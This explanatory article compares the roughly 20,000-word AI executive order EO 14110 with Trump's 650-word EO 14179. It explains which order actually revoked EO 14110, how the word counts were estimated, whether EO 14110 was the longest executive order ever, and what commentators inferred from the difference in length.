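# The length of Trump's AI order EO 14179 compared with Biden's 20,000-word EO 14110

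## The two orders and what each one did

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110) on artificial intelligence (AI). In the order, which runs to about 20,000 words, he gave dozens of federal bodies specific tasks, most with deadlines. President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed EO 14179, which is about 650 words long. In it, he told officials to review what those bodies had done under Biden's order and to write him a plan for AI within 180 days.

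### What an executive order is

An executive order is a signed, numbered directive from the US president, mainly to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. As Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, an introduction for members of Congress, an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated.

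An order can have the force of law within those limits, but it mostly binds government officials. A president generally needs a statute that allows him to put duties on private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act to have the Secretary of Commerce require developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government. A president also cannot use an order to spend more than Congress has appropriated, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024).

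A president can generally cancel a predecessor's executive order by issuing a new one. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell employees they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked that order in 2009.

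Revoking an executive order ends the president's instructions but does not automatically withdraw the memoranda, guidelines and regulations that agencies have issued under it. Much of EO 14179 deals with finding those documents and deciding what to do with each.

### Biden's order

EO 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has thirteen sections. The first is a statement of purpose, in which Biden says AI holds both "promise and peril". The second sets out eight principles for agencies, with a long paragraph on each. The third defines 33 terms, from "agency" to "watermarking".

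Biden's definition of "agency" limits the whole order by excluding independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, which the president controls less directly. Where he wanted them to act, the order uses "is encouraged to" instead of "shall".

The tasks come in sections 4 to 11. These take up the eight principles one by one, in the same order:

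| Section | Subject | One of its tasks | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safety and security | Treasury: a public report on how financial institutions can manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks | 150 days |
| 5 | Innovation and competition | State and Homeland Security: faster visa processing for AI specialists | 90 days |
| 6 | Workers | Labor: a report on how well agencies can support workers whom AI displaces | 180 days |
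| 7 | Equity and civil rights | Attorney General: a report on AI in the criminal justice system | 365 days |
| 8 | Consumers, patients, passengers and students | Health and Human Services: an AI task force | 90 days |
| 9 | Privacy | National Science Foundation: money for a network of privacy researchers | 120 days |
| 10 | The government's own use of AI | Office of Management and Budget: guidance to all agencies | 150 days |
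| 11 | Leadership abroad | Commerce: a plan for international work on AI standards | 270 days |

Most of the directives follow one pattern: a deadline, a purpose, a responsible official, other officials to consult, and then the task, often with sub-tasks. Section 4.4(b), on the risk that AI could help someone misuse synthetic DNA, is an example. Biden gave the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 180 days to set up a framework encouraging companies that sell synthetic nucleic acids to screen purchases. The director had to consult eight named officials, including the Secretary of State and the Director of National Intelligence. Within 180 days of the framework's completion, agencies that fund life-science research had to make their grantees buy from suppliers that follow it. The Department of Homeland Security had the same deadline to work out how to stress-test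 the screening, and then had to report annually.

The order's deadlines range from 30 to 540 days. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities, including 27 requirements in section 4. Some actions created binding duties, many called for a report or guidance, and a fair number required only that an official "consider" something, such as starting to write a new visa rule.

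Section 12 created a White House AI Council to coordinate this work, with a chair and 28 other named officials. Section 13 contained the general provisions, standard clauses that close most modern orders and direct no new action.

### Trump's order

EO 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has six sections, and only two of them assign work.

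Section 1, which explains the order's purpose, is four sentences long. Trump credits American leadership in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit, and calls for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Section 2 is a single sentence that makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Section 3 defines one term, artificial intelligence, by citing a paragraph of the US Code. Biden's order cited the same paragraph and also copied out its contents, so the two orders share a legal definition of AI.

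In section 4 of EO 14179, Trump gave three White House officials 180 days to submit an "action plan" for achieving the policy in section 2. The officials were his science and technology assistant, his national security assistant, and the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a new post that went to the venture capitalist David Sacks. Trump did not specify what the plan should contain. The result was the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

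The first paragraph of Section 5, "Implementation of Order Revocation", requires the same three officials to "immediately review" everything agencies did under EO 14110 and identify whatever conflicts with the new policy or stands in its way. The agency heads must then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as the law allows. If that takes time, they must grant every available exemption in the meantime. The order sets no end date for this review. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* describes it as a 180-day review, but 180 days is the deadline for the plan.

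The second paragraph of section 5 is the most specific in the order. It gives the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise two memoranda, M-24-10 and M-24-18, as necessary to fit the new policy. M-24-10 told agencies how to adopt AI and control its risks. Section 10 of Biden's order had required this guidance, and OMB issued it on March 28, 2024, the last day allowed. According to *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025), agencies had to show that their AI tools were not harming the public or stop using them. M-24-18 covered buying AI. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the practical effect of EO 14179 inside the government to depend largely on how these memoranda changed, which the order did not specify.

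Section 6 repeats Biden's general provisions word for word.

### Which order revoked EO 14110

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, by signing a third document, EO 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Under Section 2, the executive actions listed from (a) to (zzz) "are hereby revoked". The list has 78 items, the same number that Trump gave in a follow-up order in March, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

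EO 14110 is item (ggg), the 59th, in EO 14148's list of revoked orders, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The seventeen-word entry gives only the order's number, date and title, and EO 14148 contains nothing else about AI. Its opening section gives general reasons for the revocations (diversity programs, the border, climate policy) but no reason for revoking EO 14110 in particular. The list did not include every Biden order on AI. According to the notes to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, EO 14141, which Biden had signed on January 14, 2025, to speed the building of AI infrastructure, stayed in force until Trump revoked it on July 23.

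Trump revoked Biden's EO 14110 through a separate order before he signed EO 14179, and the press and lawyers described the revocation correctly at the time. Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) reported it on January 21. On the same day, Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, noted that Trump had not yet announced an AI order of his own. A law firm's client alert of January 22, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), identified the "Initial Rescissions" order as the one that revoked EO 14110. Section 5 of EO 14179, signed on January 23, therefore refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

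Even so, many people believe that EO 14179 revoked Biden's order, and the idea started with the White House. Section 1 of EO 14179 includes the sentence "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but the order doesn't revoke anything by name, and section 5 directs others to look for things to revoke. The White House's fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), went further and listed "Revokes the Biden AI Executive Order" among the effects of "today's executive order". Trump repeated the mistake in December 2025 in EO 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he wrote that "pursuant to" EO 14179 he had "revoked my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

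The mistaken claim that EO 14179 revoked Biden's order also appears in reference works. The OECD (2026), an organization of mostly wealthy countries, makes it in its database of AI policies. The same entry misdates the signing of EO 14179 to January 20, which makes the error harder to notice. AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* also makes the claim.

The legal record leaves little doubt that EO 14148 revoked Biden's EO 14110. Trump had to notify Congress of the revocation because Biden's order had amended an earlier one that declared a national emergency over cyberattacks. In his March 17, 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, Trump reported that EO 14110 "was revoked by Executive Order 14148". The notes to the US Code that Counsel Stack reproduces also cite section 2(ggg) of EO 14148 for the revocation.

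The mix-up matters for any comparison of length because it makes the two orders look like rival versions of a president's AI policy. Trump divided the work among three documents. He repealed Biden's order with a line in EO 14148, used EO 14179 to start undoing actions taken under it and to commission a new policy, and left the policy itself to the AI Action Plan. Some accounts from January 2025 already described EO 14179 this way. Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025) presented it as a call for a plan plus "a process for revoking actions" taken under Biden's order. Eric Gastfriend, who headed the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told O'Brien and Parvini that it was "a placeholder" until the administration could develop a full strategy.

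It is less clear how much was left to clean up. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Biden order's work "is completed, whether or not it's rescinded", since agencies had already written the reports and recommendations. The Council on Foreign Relations also judged that the tasks were essentially complete and that the repeal itself had little substantive effect. That seems right for most of the studies, which were due in 2024, but it is too strong for the order as a whole, because AI developers had a continuing duty to report, which lost its basis in the order on January 20.

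Several deadlines had also not yet arrived. According to Harris and Jaikaran, agencies had until January 22, 2025, two days after the repeal, to review their data for information that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. OMB had until June 2025 to issue guidance on labeling the government's own digital content. Biden's 540-day deadline for founding four more National AI Research Institutes would have fallen in April 2025. Agencies may have finished some of this work early, but they no longer had a presidential order to complete the rest. Gastfriend said that agencies had frozen work on Biden's AI policies even before Trump signed EO 14179.

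## How many words each order has

Trump's order is 650 words long by hand count. Biden's is roughly 30 times as long, at an estimated 19,800 words, though that estimate could be off by about 200 words either way.

### Counting EO 14179

The count uses the text in the Federal Register, the US government's official daily journal. It includes section headings but leaves out the title and signature. A hyphenated word such as "world-class" counts as one word, and so does a paragraph label such as "(a)".

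| Part of EO 14179 | Words |
|---|---|
| Opening formula | 24 |
| Section 1, purpose | 108 |
| Section 2, policy | 30 |
| Section 3, definition | 22 |
| Section 4, action plan | 112 |
| Section 5, review of actions under Biden's order | 238 |
| Section 6, general provisions | 116 |
| Total | 650 |

Other counting rules would change the total only a little. Leaving out section numbers, headings and paragraph labels lowers it to 615 words, and adding the order's number, title, date and signature raises it to about 675.

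The 650 words include two boilerplate parts: the opening, in which the president invokes his authority under the Constitution and the law, and the general provisions. Without these, 510 words remain, 350 of them in Sections 4 and 5, which contain the order's instructions.

Section 4 of EO 14179 has 112 words. Of these, 75 identify the officials who must write the AI Action Plan or help with it, and 21 state the task.

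### Estimating EO 14110

The published figures for the length of Biden's order are all round numbers. Scientific American called it "nearly 20,000 words long" in the week he signed it. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani put it at "about 20,000 words" in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, and the think tank New America used "20,000-word" in *Public Interest Technologists React to Executive Order on AI* (2023). Kramer, Leavens and Scarlat (2024) wrote "over 20,000 words" in the introduction to *Harnessing AI for efficient analysis of complex policy documents* and "approximately 20,000 words" in the methods section. None of these sources gives an exact count or explains where the number came from.

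The official text of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) can be used to check its reported word count. The file in the government's edition of presidential documents has about 138,400 characters, including spaces. Headers, notes and a subject index take up roughly 2,400 of those, leaving 136,000 for the order itself. A hand count of a little under half the text, taken from the beginning and end of the order, found 9,316 words, with an average of 6.87 characters per word, including spaces and punctuation. At that average, the whole order has about 19,800 words.

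The main uncertainty is whether the uncounted middle of EO 14110 has longer or shorter words than the rest. The tasks there are drafted in much the same way, so a margin of 1% seems reasonable, which puts the order between 19,600 and 20,000 words. "Nearly 20,000" is therefore the best of the published descriptions. "Over 20,000" is probably slightly too high for the order alone, but including the index and notes would bring the total to about 20,100.

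The character count has to come from the same file as the average number of characters per word, because layout adds characters. The Oregon legislature's website has a copy of the White House web version, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), which runs to about 142,300 characters even though it lacks the index. Much of the excess is double spaces, indents and blank lines. Dividing that total by the 6.87 average would give about 20,700 words, nearly a thousand too many.

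EO 14110 is long enough that using it takes a lot of time. Kramer and colleagues at the nonprofit research organization MITRE chose it as a test of AI systems partly because several people there had spent tens of hours working through it and a related draft memorandum. They also gave three analysts with health policy experience four hours to extract three lists from the order, and all three used the full time. For one list, the analysts had to find every action due within six months, and they found 73% of them. EO 14179, by comparison, has two numbered deadlines.

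### Where the extra words come from

The difference in length between the orders varies greatly from part to part. In the table below, the figure for Biden's tasks is the 19,800 total minus the other parts, so it has the same margin of error of about 200 words.

| Part | EO 14110 | EO 14179 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening formula | 26 | 24 | 1 to 1 |
| Purpose | 237 | 108 | 2 to 1 |
| Policy | 1,350 | 30 | 45 to 1 |
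| Definitions | 1,310 | 22 | 60 to 1 |
| Tasks and implementation | about 16,750 | 350 | 48 to 1 |
| General provisions | 116 | 116 | 1 to 1 |
| Total | about 19,800 | 650 | 30 to 1 |

Biden's order is 30 times as long as Trump's overall, and nearly 39 times as long without the opening formula and general provisions. This boilerplate makes up more than a fifth of Trump's order and under 1% of Biden's, so the overall ratio somewhat understates the difference in substance.

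The two orders define AI the same way but use different numbers of words. Trump's section 3 takes 22 words, including the heading, because it only cites the statutory paragraph, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Biden's version in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) takes 74 words, 16 to cite the paragraph and 58 to write out what it contains, beginning with "a machine-based system". The extra 58 words save readers from looking up the statute.

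Copying out that definition accounts for very little of the gap. The other 32 definitions in Biden's order account for more, at about 1,230 words, and his full definitions section is twice as long as EO 14179. Around a third of the 32, like Trump's definition, only point to a statute, an earlier order or another government document. Most of the rest explain technical terms that Biden needed for particular tasks. The longest, at 163 words, is for "dual-use foundation model", a broadly capable AI model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden needed the term for his reporting requirement. He also defined "integer operation" and "floating-point operation", two kinds of computer arithmetic, because the requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> of them. No task in Trump's order requires these terms.

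Most of the extra length in Biden's order is in the tasks. The subsection on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, one of many items in section 4, has about 630 words, almost as many as Trump's entire order. Section 12, on the White House AI Council, has about 350, as many as all of the instructions in Trump's order.

Biden's order is longer than Trump's more because it has more tasks than because each task takes more words. Biden's instruction to the Treasury to publish a report on AI and cybersecurity in finance takes 31 words, while Trump's instruction to revise two OMB memoranda takes 39. Harris and Jaikaran count more than 100 actions in Biden's order, which gives an average of at most about 170 words each, including the section on the council. Trump's order has three main tasks (write a plan, review and undo actions under Biden's order, revise the memoranda), which average about 117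 words. The second could reasonably be split into several steps, lowering Trump's average to perhaps 60, but the number of tasks would still explain more of the difference.

### Why the page counts differ

Page counts for Biden's order vary widely. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), called it a "111-page laundry list". *What To Know About The White House's Sweeping AI Directive* (Grande, 2023) described a "100-plus-page document" on the night of the signing. *Biden's Wide-Ranging Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Sets Stage For Regulation*, by Aft, Allchin and colleagues at the law firm Baker McKenzie, called it a "63-page Executive Order". The version the White House sent to Congress, printed as a House document, has 46 pages. The order takes up 39 pages in the government's edition of presidential documents and 36 in the Federal Register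 (pages 75191 to 75226).

Page counts for Biden's order vary with the layout, though the text is the same. The 111-page figure is for the White House release, which reporters had before the Federal Register published the order on November 1. Pages in the release average about 180 words, against 550 in the Federal Register. Comparing the release's 111 pages with the two Federal Register pages of Trump's order would give a ratio of more than 55 to 1, nearly double the ratio in words.

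Using the same publication for both orders avoids that mistake but creates a smaller one in the other direction. EO 14179 occupies pages 8741 and 8742 of the Federal Register, so the ratio in pages is 36 to 2, or 18 to 1. But the first page has 519 words, while the second has only 131 and is mostly blank. At the average number of words per page in Biden's order, EO 14179 would fill about 1.2 pages, and the ratio would be back to about 30 to 1. The edition of presidential documents has the same problem, because Trump's order only partly fills the second of its two pages there, and the ratio is 39 to 2.

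Rounding up to a full page makes little difference to a 36-page order, so Federal Register pages are a reasonable way to compare Biden's order with other very long ones and to check the claim that it was the longest ever. Word count is better for comparing it with EO 14179, because rounding matters a lot for a two-page order.

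## Whether Biden's order was the longest ever issued

Biden's order is not the longest executive order. An order Trump signed in 2018 takes up 465 pages of the Federal Register, compared with 36 for EO 14110. Nearly all of those 465 pages are annexes, which are documents a president attaches to an order and can make legally part of it. If annexes don't count, Biden's order may well be the longest, but nobody seems to have checked.

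### Where the claim came from

Cameron Kerry, a scholar at the Brookings Institution, seems to have been the first to state the claim clearly. In a collection of comments that Brookings (2024) published for the first anniversary of Biden's order, he called the order "the longest in history at 110 pages". He gave no source and did not name the previous record holder.

The figure of 110 pages probably comes from the White House release, whose sparsely filled pages make its page count a poor basis for comparison with older orders. Kerry also made the remark in passing, while mainly discussing the guidance that OMB wrote under the order and its resemblance to the European Union's AI Act. In the same paragraph, he gave the order's longest deadline as 270 days, though some ran to 540. He seems unlikely to have compared the order's length with that of others.

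Pirate Wires, an online publication about technology and politics, later repeated the claim in an article on what Biden's former AI staff were doing, calling the order "the longest ever written (per Brookings)". The article omitted the page count and attributed one scholar's comment to Brookings, although Brookings notes on the page with the comment that its publications represent only their authors' views. A reader could easily assume that Brookings had ranked executive orders by length.

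The claim doesn't appear to have started with Biden. In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he described the order as more important for AI safety than any earlier government action, but he didn't mention its length. Two weeks later, *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's AI institute, called it the "most comprehensive AI-related executive order to date", a much narrower claim about how much it covers compared with other AI orders. Someone may still have called it the longest ever before Kerry did, since reporters remarked on its length from the start.

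There doesn't seem to be a published ranking of executive orders by length, although the data for a partial one is easy to get. The Federal Register's online service gives each order's page count. *Demo Notebook*, a data analysis exercise from 2025, includes those figures for 969 orders published since January 2005, but its charts show only how many orders each president signed.

The ten most recent orders in that data, all published in July 2025, are one to five pages long. Three of them are Trump orders on AI or data centers, at three or four pages each. Biden's order is far longer, at 36 pages, which may be why the claim sounded plausible enough to repeat.

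### The 465-page order

Trump signed EO 13825 on March 1, 2018, to amend the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for US military trials. The full text, *2018 Amendments to the Manual for Courts-Martial, United States* (2018), runs from page 9889 to page 10353 of the Federal Register.

The body of the order, which ends with Trump's signature, is about 1,300 words long and fills three of those pages. Most of its twelve sections set when the changes take effect and which cases they apply to. In section 1, Trump amends the manual as described in Annex 1, which he declares "attached to and made a part of this order". He does the same with Annex 2 in section 4. The annexes fill the other 462 pages.

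Annex 1 starts by going through the manual rule by rule and printing a new version of each rule it changes. One of the first changes is to a rule against giving defense lawyers worse performance ratings for representing their clients zealously. Others deal with who can grant a witness immunity and who can look at sealed evidence. The annex often prints deleted words next to their replacements, so some of its length is text that Trump was removing. Annex 2 makes further changes to the manual, which took effect on January 1, 2019, the same day as the Military Justice Act of 2016. Some of the annex's rules implement that act.

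The page count overstates the length of EO 13825 because the annex pages reproduce a separately typed document and hold fewer words than normal Federal Register pages. The first three have roughly 230 to 300 words each, compared with an average of about 550 per page in Biden's order. If the rest are similar, the annexes have more than 100,000 words, at least five times as many as EO 14110. Biden's order would be longer only if the annex pages averaged fewer than about 40 words.

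Biden's order was not the longest by page count either, which is the measure Kerry used. EO 13825 has more than four times the 110 pages he gave for Biden's order, and the opening pages of its annexes have more words than the average page of the White House release.

Earlier presidents used executive orders to issue the entire manual for military trials. *Executive Order 11476* (Nixon, 1969) prescribed a revised edition of the 1969 manual. Nixon's own text is two paragraphs long, and the manual appeared in Part II of the Federal Register for June 28, 1969. Ronald Reagan issued another edition through EO 12473 in 1984, and Trump amended that edition in 2018. The complete manual is as long as a book, so these two orders are almost certainly also longer than Biden's.

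Courts-martial orders are easy to miss in a search for long orders because common reference copies leave out their annexes. The government's edition of presidential documents includes only the three-page body of *Executive Order 13825* (2018), with a note that the annex is in the Federal Register. The copy in the American Presidency Project, an online archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara, also stops at Trump's signature but has no such note. Anyone who ranked the archive's orders by word count would get 1,300 words for EO 13825 and conclude that Biden's order was about 15 times as long. There is no evidence that Kerry made this mistake, but even a careful person could.

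### Whether it has the longest body

EO 14110 could still be the longest executive order if only the body of each order counts. Biden's order has no annexes, so its length would stay the same, while EO 13825 would shrink to three pages. Reagan's 1981 order on the intelligence agencies, EO 12333, is well known for its long body but takes up only about 14 pages of the Federal Register. That comparison supports the narrower claim but is far from proving it.

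Nixon's 1969 order is a harder case because it is not clear where its body ends. He prescribed "the following Manual" rather than attaching it as an annex, which suggests that the manual is part of the order's own text. A rule that excludes annexes would therefore remove most of Trump's 2018 order but arguably keep all of Nixon's. To give Biden the record, the rule would have to exclude any rulebook that a president issues by executive order, whether attached or not.

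Checking even this version would take a lot of work. Presidents have issued at least 15,892 executive orders since the country's founding, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, an annual report on federal regulation from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Franklin Roosevelt issued 3,467. The 969 orders in *Demo Notebook* are about 6% of the total.

Earlier records are also worse. According to the American Presidency Project, the State Department began numbering orders only in 1907, starting with those in its files from 1862 onward. It also dates more thorough documentation to 1936, when the Federal Register system began. Officials sometimes found an uncounted order and fitted it into the sequence by adding a letter to an existing number, as with 7709-A.

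Checking the orders issued since 1936 would take less work than their total number suggests. Someone could use Federal Register page counts to find the few that are roughly as long as Biden's or longer, then separate the body of each from any annexes and count the words in close cases. Orders from before 1936 have no uniform page count, so someone would have to find and measure each text. A 20,000-word order from that period would be surprising, but gaps in the records make it hard to rule out.

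### Whether annexes should count

The best reason to leave annexes out is that people who call an order the longest ever usually mean that the president ordered an unusual amount of new work, which isn't true of the courts-martial orders. In the body of EO 13825, Trump gives only one new assignment, directing the Secretary of Defense in section 12 to issue nonbinding guidance on deciding what to do with criminal charges. Stanford HAI counted 150 requirements in Biden's order. The annexes to EO 13825 revise an existing rulebook and contain no program like Biden's for a whole area of policy.

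*Measuring the Content, Not Just the Number, of Executive Orders and Proclamations*, from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, supports part of this argument. It warns that simply counting orders, pages or words "can produce misleading statistics", and proposes using the frequency of restrictions in a text as a rough measure of how restrictive it is. But Biden's order might not rank first by that measure either, because rules for trials consist largely of requirements and prohibitions, while many of the tasks in Biden's order were to write a report or consider a change.

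The case for counting annexes is that they have the same legal force as the body. Trump made them part of his order under authority that Congress gave the president in the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the law that governs the armed forces. Section 2 bars the use of Annex 1 to punish an act that was not punishable when it was committed, a protection that would be pointless if the annex were only background material. For a service member on trial, the annexes' rules on immunity and evidence matter at least as much as anything in the three-page body.

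Counting only the body is also not a very good way to measure an order's length, because the count depends on where material is placed, which is partly a drafting choice. Biden could have moved his 33 definitions to an annex that was part of the order. This would have shortened the body by about 1,300 words without changing what agencies had to do.

The case for counting annexes seems stronger if the claim is about the length of a legal document, which is the most natural reading of "the longest in history." Leaving them out makes more sense for a different claim, that Biden's order is the longest to set out a policy program. That could easily be true and is probably close to what Kerry meant, but neither he nor Pirate Wires included that qualification.

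## What commentators took the difference in length to show

Several commentators remarked on how long Biden's order was, and at least one on how short Trump's was, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two. Their comments suggest three conclusions a reader might draw from the difference: that a long order means heavy regulation, that a long order achieves more, and that a short order means little policy. Each has some merit, but the documents don't support any of them well.

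### How commentators used length

In 2023, commentators mostly treated the size of Biden's order as a sign of its scope. On the morning of the signing, Boak and O'Brien (2023) of the Associated Press wrote that the order would give agencies "an extensive to-do list". Narayanan and colleagues mentioned the word count in the same sentence as the order's attempt to cover every benefit and risk of AI. They called the order "bold in its breadth and ambition", but also "a bit of an experiment".

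Politico suggested, in a passage that Political Wire quoted, that the "vast scale" of Biden's order was an effort to "paper over" tension between rival AI factions in Washington, some of them influential in the Democratic Party. The order does have something for each camp, such as visas and research money for the industry and civil rights reviews for its critics. But a White House that only wanted to cover every issue would have written much the same document.

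By the time of the repeal, the length of Biden's order had become a complaint. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, the head of the AI company Scale, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the order "had a lot in it". The newspaper reported that he thought it was too long but declined to name anything harmful in it, and that he strongly agreed with some parts. The day after Trump signed EO 14179, the Council on Foreign Relations called it "short" without judging its length.

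### Whether a long order means heavy regulation

In its fact sheet on EO 14179, the White House said that Biden's order had "established unnecessarily burdensome requirements" for companies that develop and deploy AI. Most of the text of Biden's order consists of instructions to agencies, so its length does not by itself support this claim. Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*, a law firm's summary, also describes agencies as the order's main audience, but notes some requirements for private companies.

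The most important of these requirements is in section 4.2. Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the government broad powers over private companies, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. Companies had to keep the government informed about:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats
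- who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior, and what the company had done to make the model safer

Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the reporting requirement covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences. For clusters, the main threshold was a capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

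By hand count, the reporting duty and its thresholds take up 503 words, or about 2.5% of Biden's order. With the definitions of five technical terms that the duty depends on, the share is about 4%. In the rest of section 4.2, Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models and to make sure that foreign resellers check their customers' identities. A proposed rule doesn't bind anyone until an agency makes it final, but even with these passages, section 4.2 is only about 1,540 words, or just under 8% of the order.

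The share of the text is a poor measure of the burden on companies, though. A single sentence requiring a government license for every large model would have mattered more to developers than everything else in Biden's order. The order instead required disclosure. Narayanan and colleagues noted that it had no licensing or liability rules and that every openly released model at the time was well below the reporting threshold. They also thought that the resulting registry could lead to licensing. It is hard to say how burdensome the reports were in practice because they were confidential and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted, little is publicly known about them.

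A better argument for the White House's view is that Biden asked many agencies to look for things to regulate. He told officials to take steps toward making AI safety guidelines mandatory for owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. He told the Department of Health and Human Services to write a strategy for regulating AI in drug development, and encouraged independent agencies to consider new consumer protection rules. These tasks put no immediate duties on companies but could have led to many, so in this respect the order's length does reflect how much regulation might have followed.

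The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) later made the weaker and more accurate claim that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", rather than that it had established one.

Even so, much of the order's length has nothing to do with restricting companies. Section 5, on innovation and competition, takes up nearly six of the 39 pages in the Biden administration's official text, while the reporting duty fills about one. Section 5 directed agencies to speed up visas for AI experts, fund research institutes and give researchers access to computing power. Parts of section 10 also made AI easier to use, including a passage that discouraged agencies from imposing broad bans on generative AI.

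Some critics of Biden's order had objections that didn't depend on its length. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) reported that they attacked his use of emergency powers to make companies share information. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, said there was "not a national emergency" on AI.

Short orders can also burden companies. Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" makes ideological neutrality a condition for selling language models to agencies. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) argues that this is "hardly 'deregulation'" because developers have to guess what a vague standard means, which would be hardest for small firms. The order applies only to companies that want federal business, but it affects the content of a model's output, which Biden's reporting duty did not.

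### Whether a long order achieves more

In October 2024, on the first anniversary of Biden's order, his White House counted more than 100 completed actions. This is the best evidence that the length was useful. Most of the extra words name a responsible official, a task and a deadline, which makes it easier to check whether someone has done the work.

The result was also better than some people had expected. In 2023, Narayanan and colleagues worried that agencies might lack the money and expertise to carry out Biden's order. They pointed to a 2020 order that had required agencies to publish lists of how they used AI, a far easier task. Three years later, compliance with the 2020 order was still "highly uneven and inadequate".

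But the count of 100 came from the administration being judged, and it measures activity rather than effects. It counts a major product, such as the rules for agencies' own use of AI, the same as a minor report. Officials could also complete a task to "consider" a change without changing anything.

The length of Biden's order didn't protect it from repeal, since Trump revoked all of it with one line in a list. What survived depended more on what agencies had already produced. Givens, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that companies, state governments and federal agencies were using the reports written under the order.

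Some of the work continued under Trump. Biden had given the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which shares computing power and data with researchers. The AI Action Plan recommends expanding companies' contributions to the pilot and turning it into a lasting operation. It also calls for more AI testbeds, facilities for trying out new systems, and for formalizing a council of the agencies' chief AI officers. Biden's order had called for testbeds and required agencies to appoint those officers.

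Both presidents mostly got the documents they asked for, though EO 14179 was far shorter than EO 14110. Under Trump's order, OMB replaced the two Biden memoranda in April 2025, and the White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23, a day after the deadline for submitting it to Trump. Trump had asked for much less than Biden, so the comparison doesn't show that short orders are more efficient.

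### Whether a short order means little policy

EO 14179 contained little new AI policy when Trump signed it. Axios (2025) reported that David Sacks said at the signing that "we're basically announcing the administration's policy" to dominate AI. The order left the means to a future plan. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had already called the repeal of Biden's order "politically motivated" with "no thoughtful replacement". O'Brien and Parvini reported that she found EO 14179 "backward looking".

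That criticism was fair in January 2025, but it applies to one document rather than to Trump's AI policy. The White House presented EO 14179 in its fact sheet as building on his first term. He had signed the first executive order on AI in 2019, and another in 2020 on how agencies should use it. Biden kept the 2020 order and cited it several times in his own, so a new Trump order didn't need to cover all of the same ground.

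The AI Action Plan later supplied much of what EO 14179 lacked. Trump had stated the task in 21 words, and officials responded with a plan of roughly 8,400 words, not counting footnotes. It covers open models, worker retraining, the power grid, export controls and biosecurity, among other subjects. Morgan Lewis' *US Administration Rolls Out 'America's AI Action Plan'* (2025) counts more than 90 policy actions, while Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) counts over 100. The totals probably differ because some bullet points contain several actions.

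These actions differ from the tasks in Biden's order. Officials listed them under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", often with a lead agency but generally without a deadline. Morgan Lewis describes the plan as largely not self-executing, meaning that most of it has no effect until someone takes a further step, and some parts may need money or legislation from Congress. Biden's tasks mostly used "shall" and took effect when he signed the order.

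Trump signed three orders based on the plan's recommendations the day it came out. The order on "woke AI" carried out a recommendation about federal purchasing. The other two aimed to speed up the building of data centers and promote exports of American AI.

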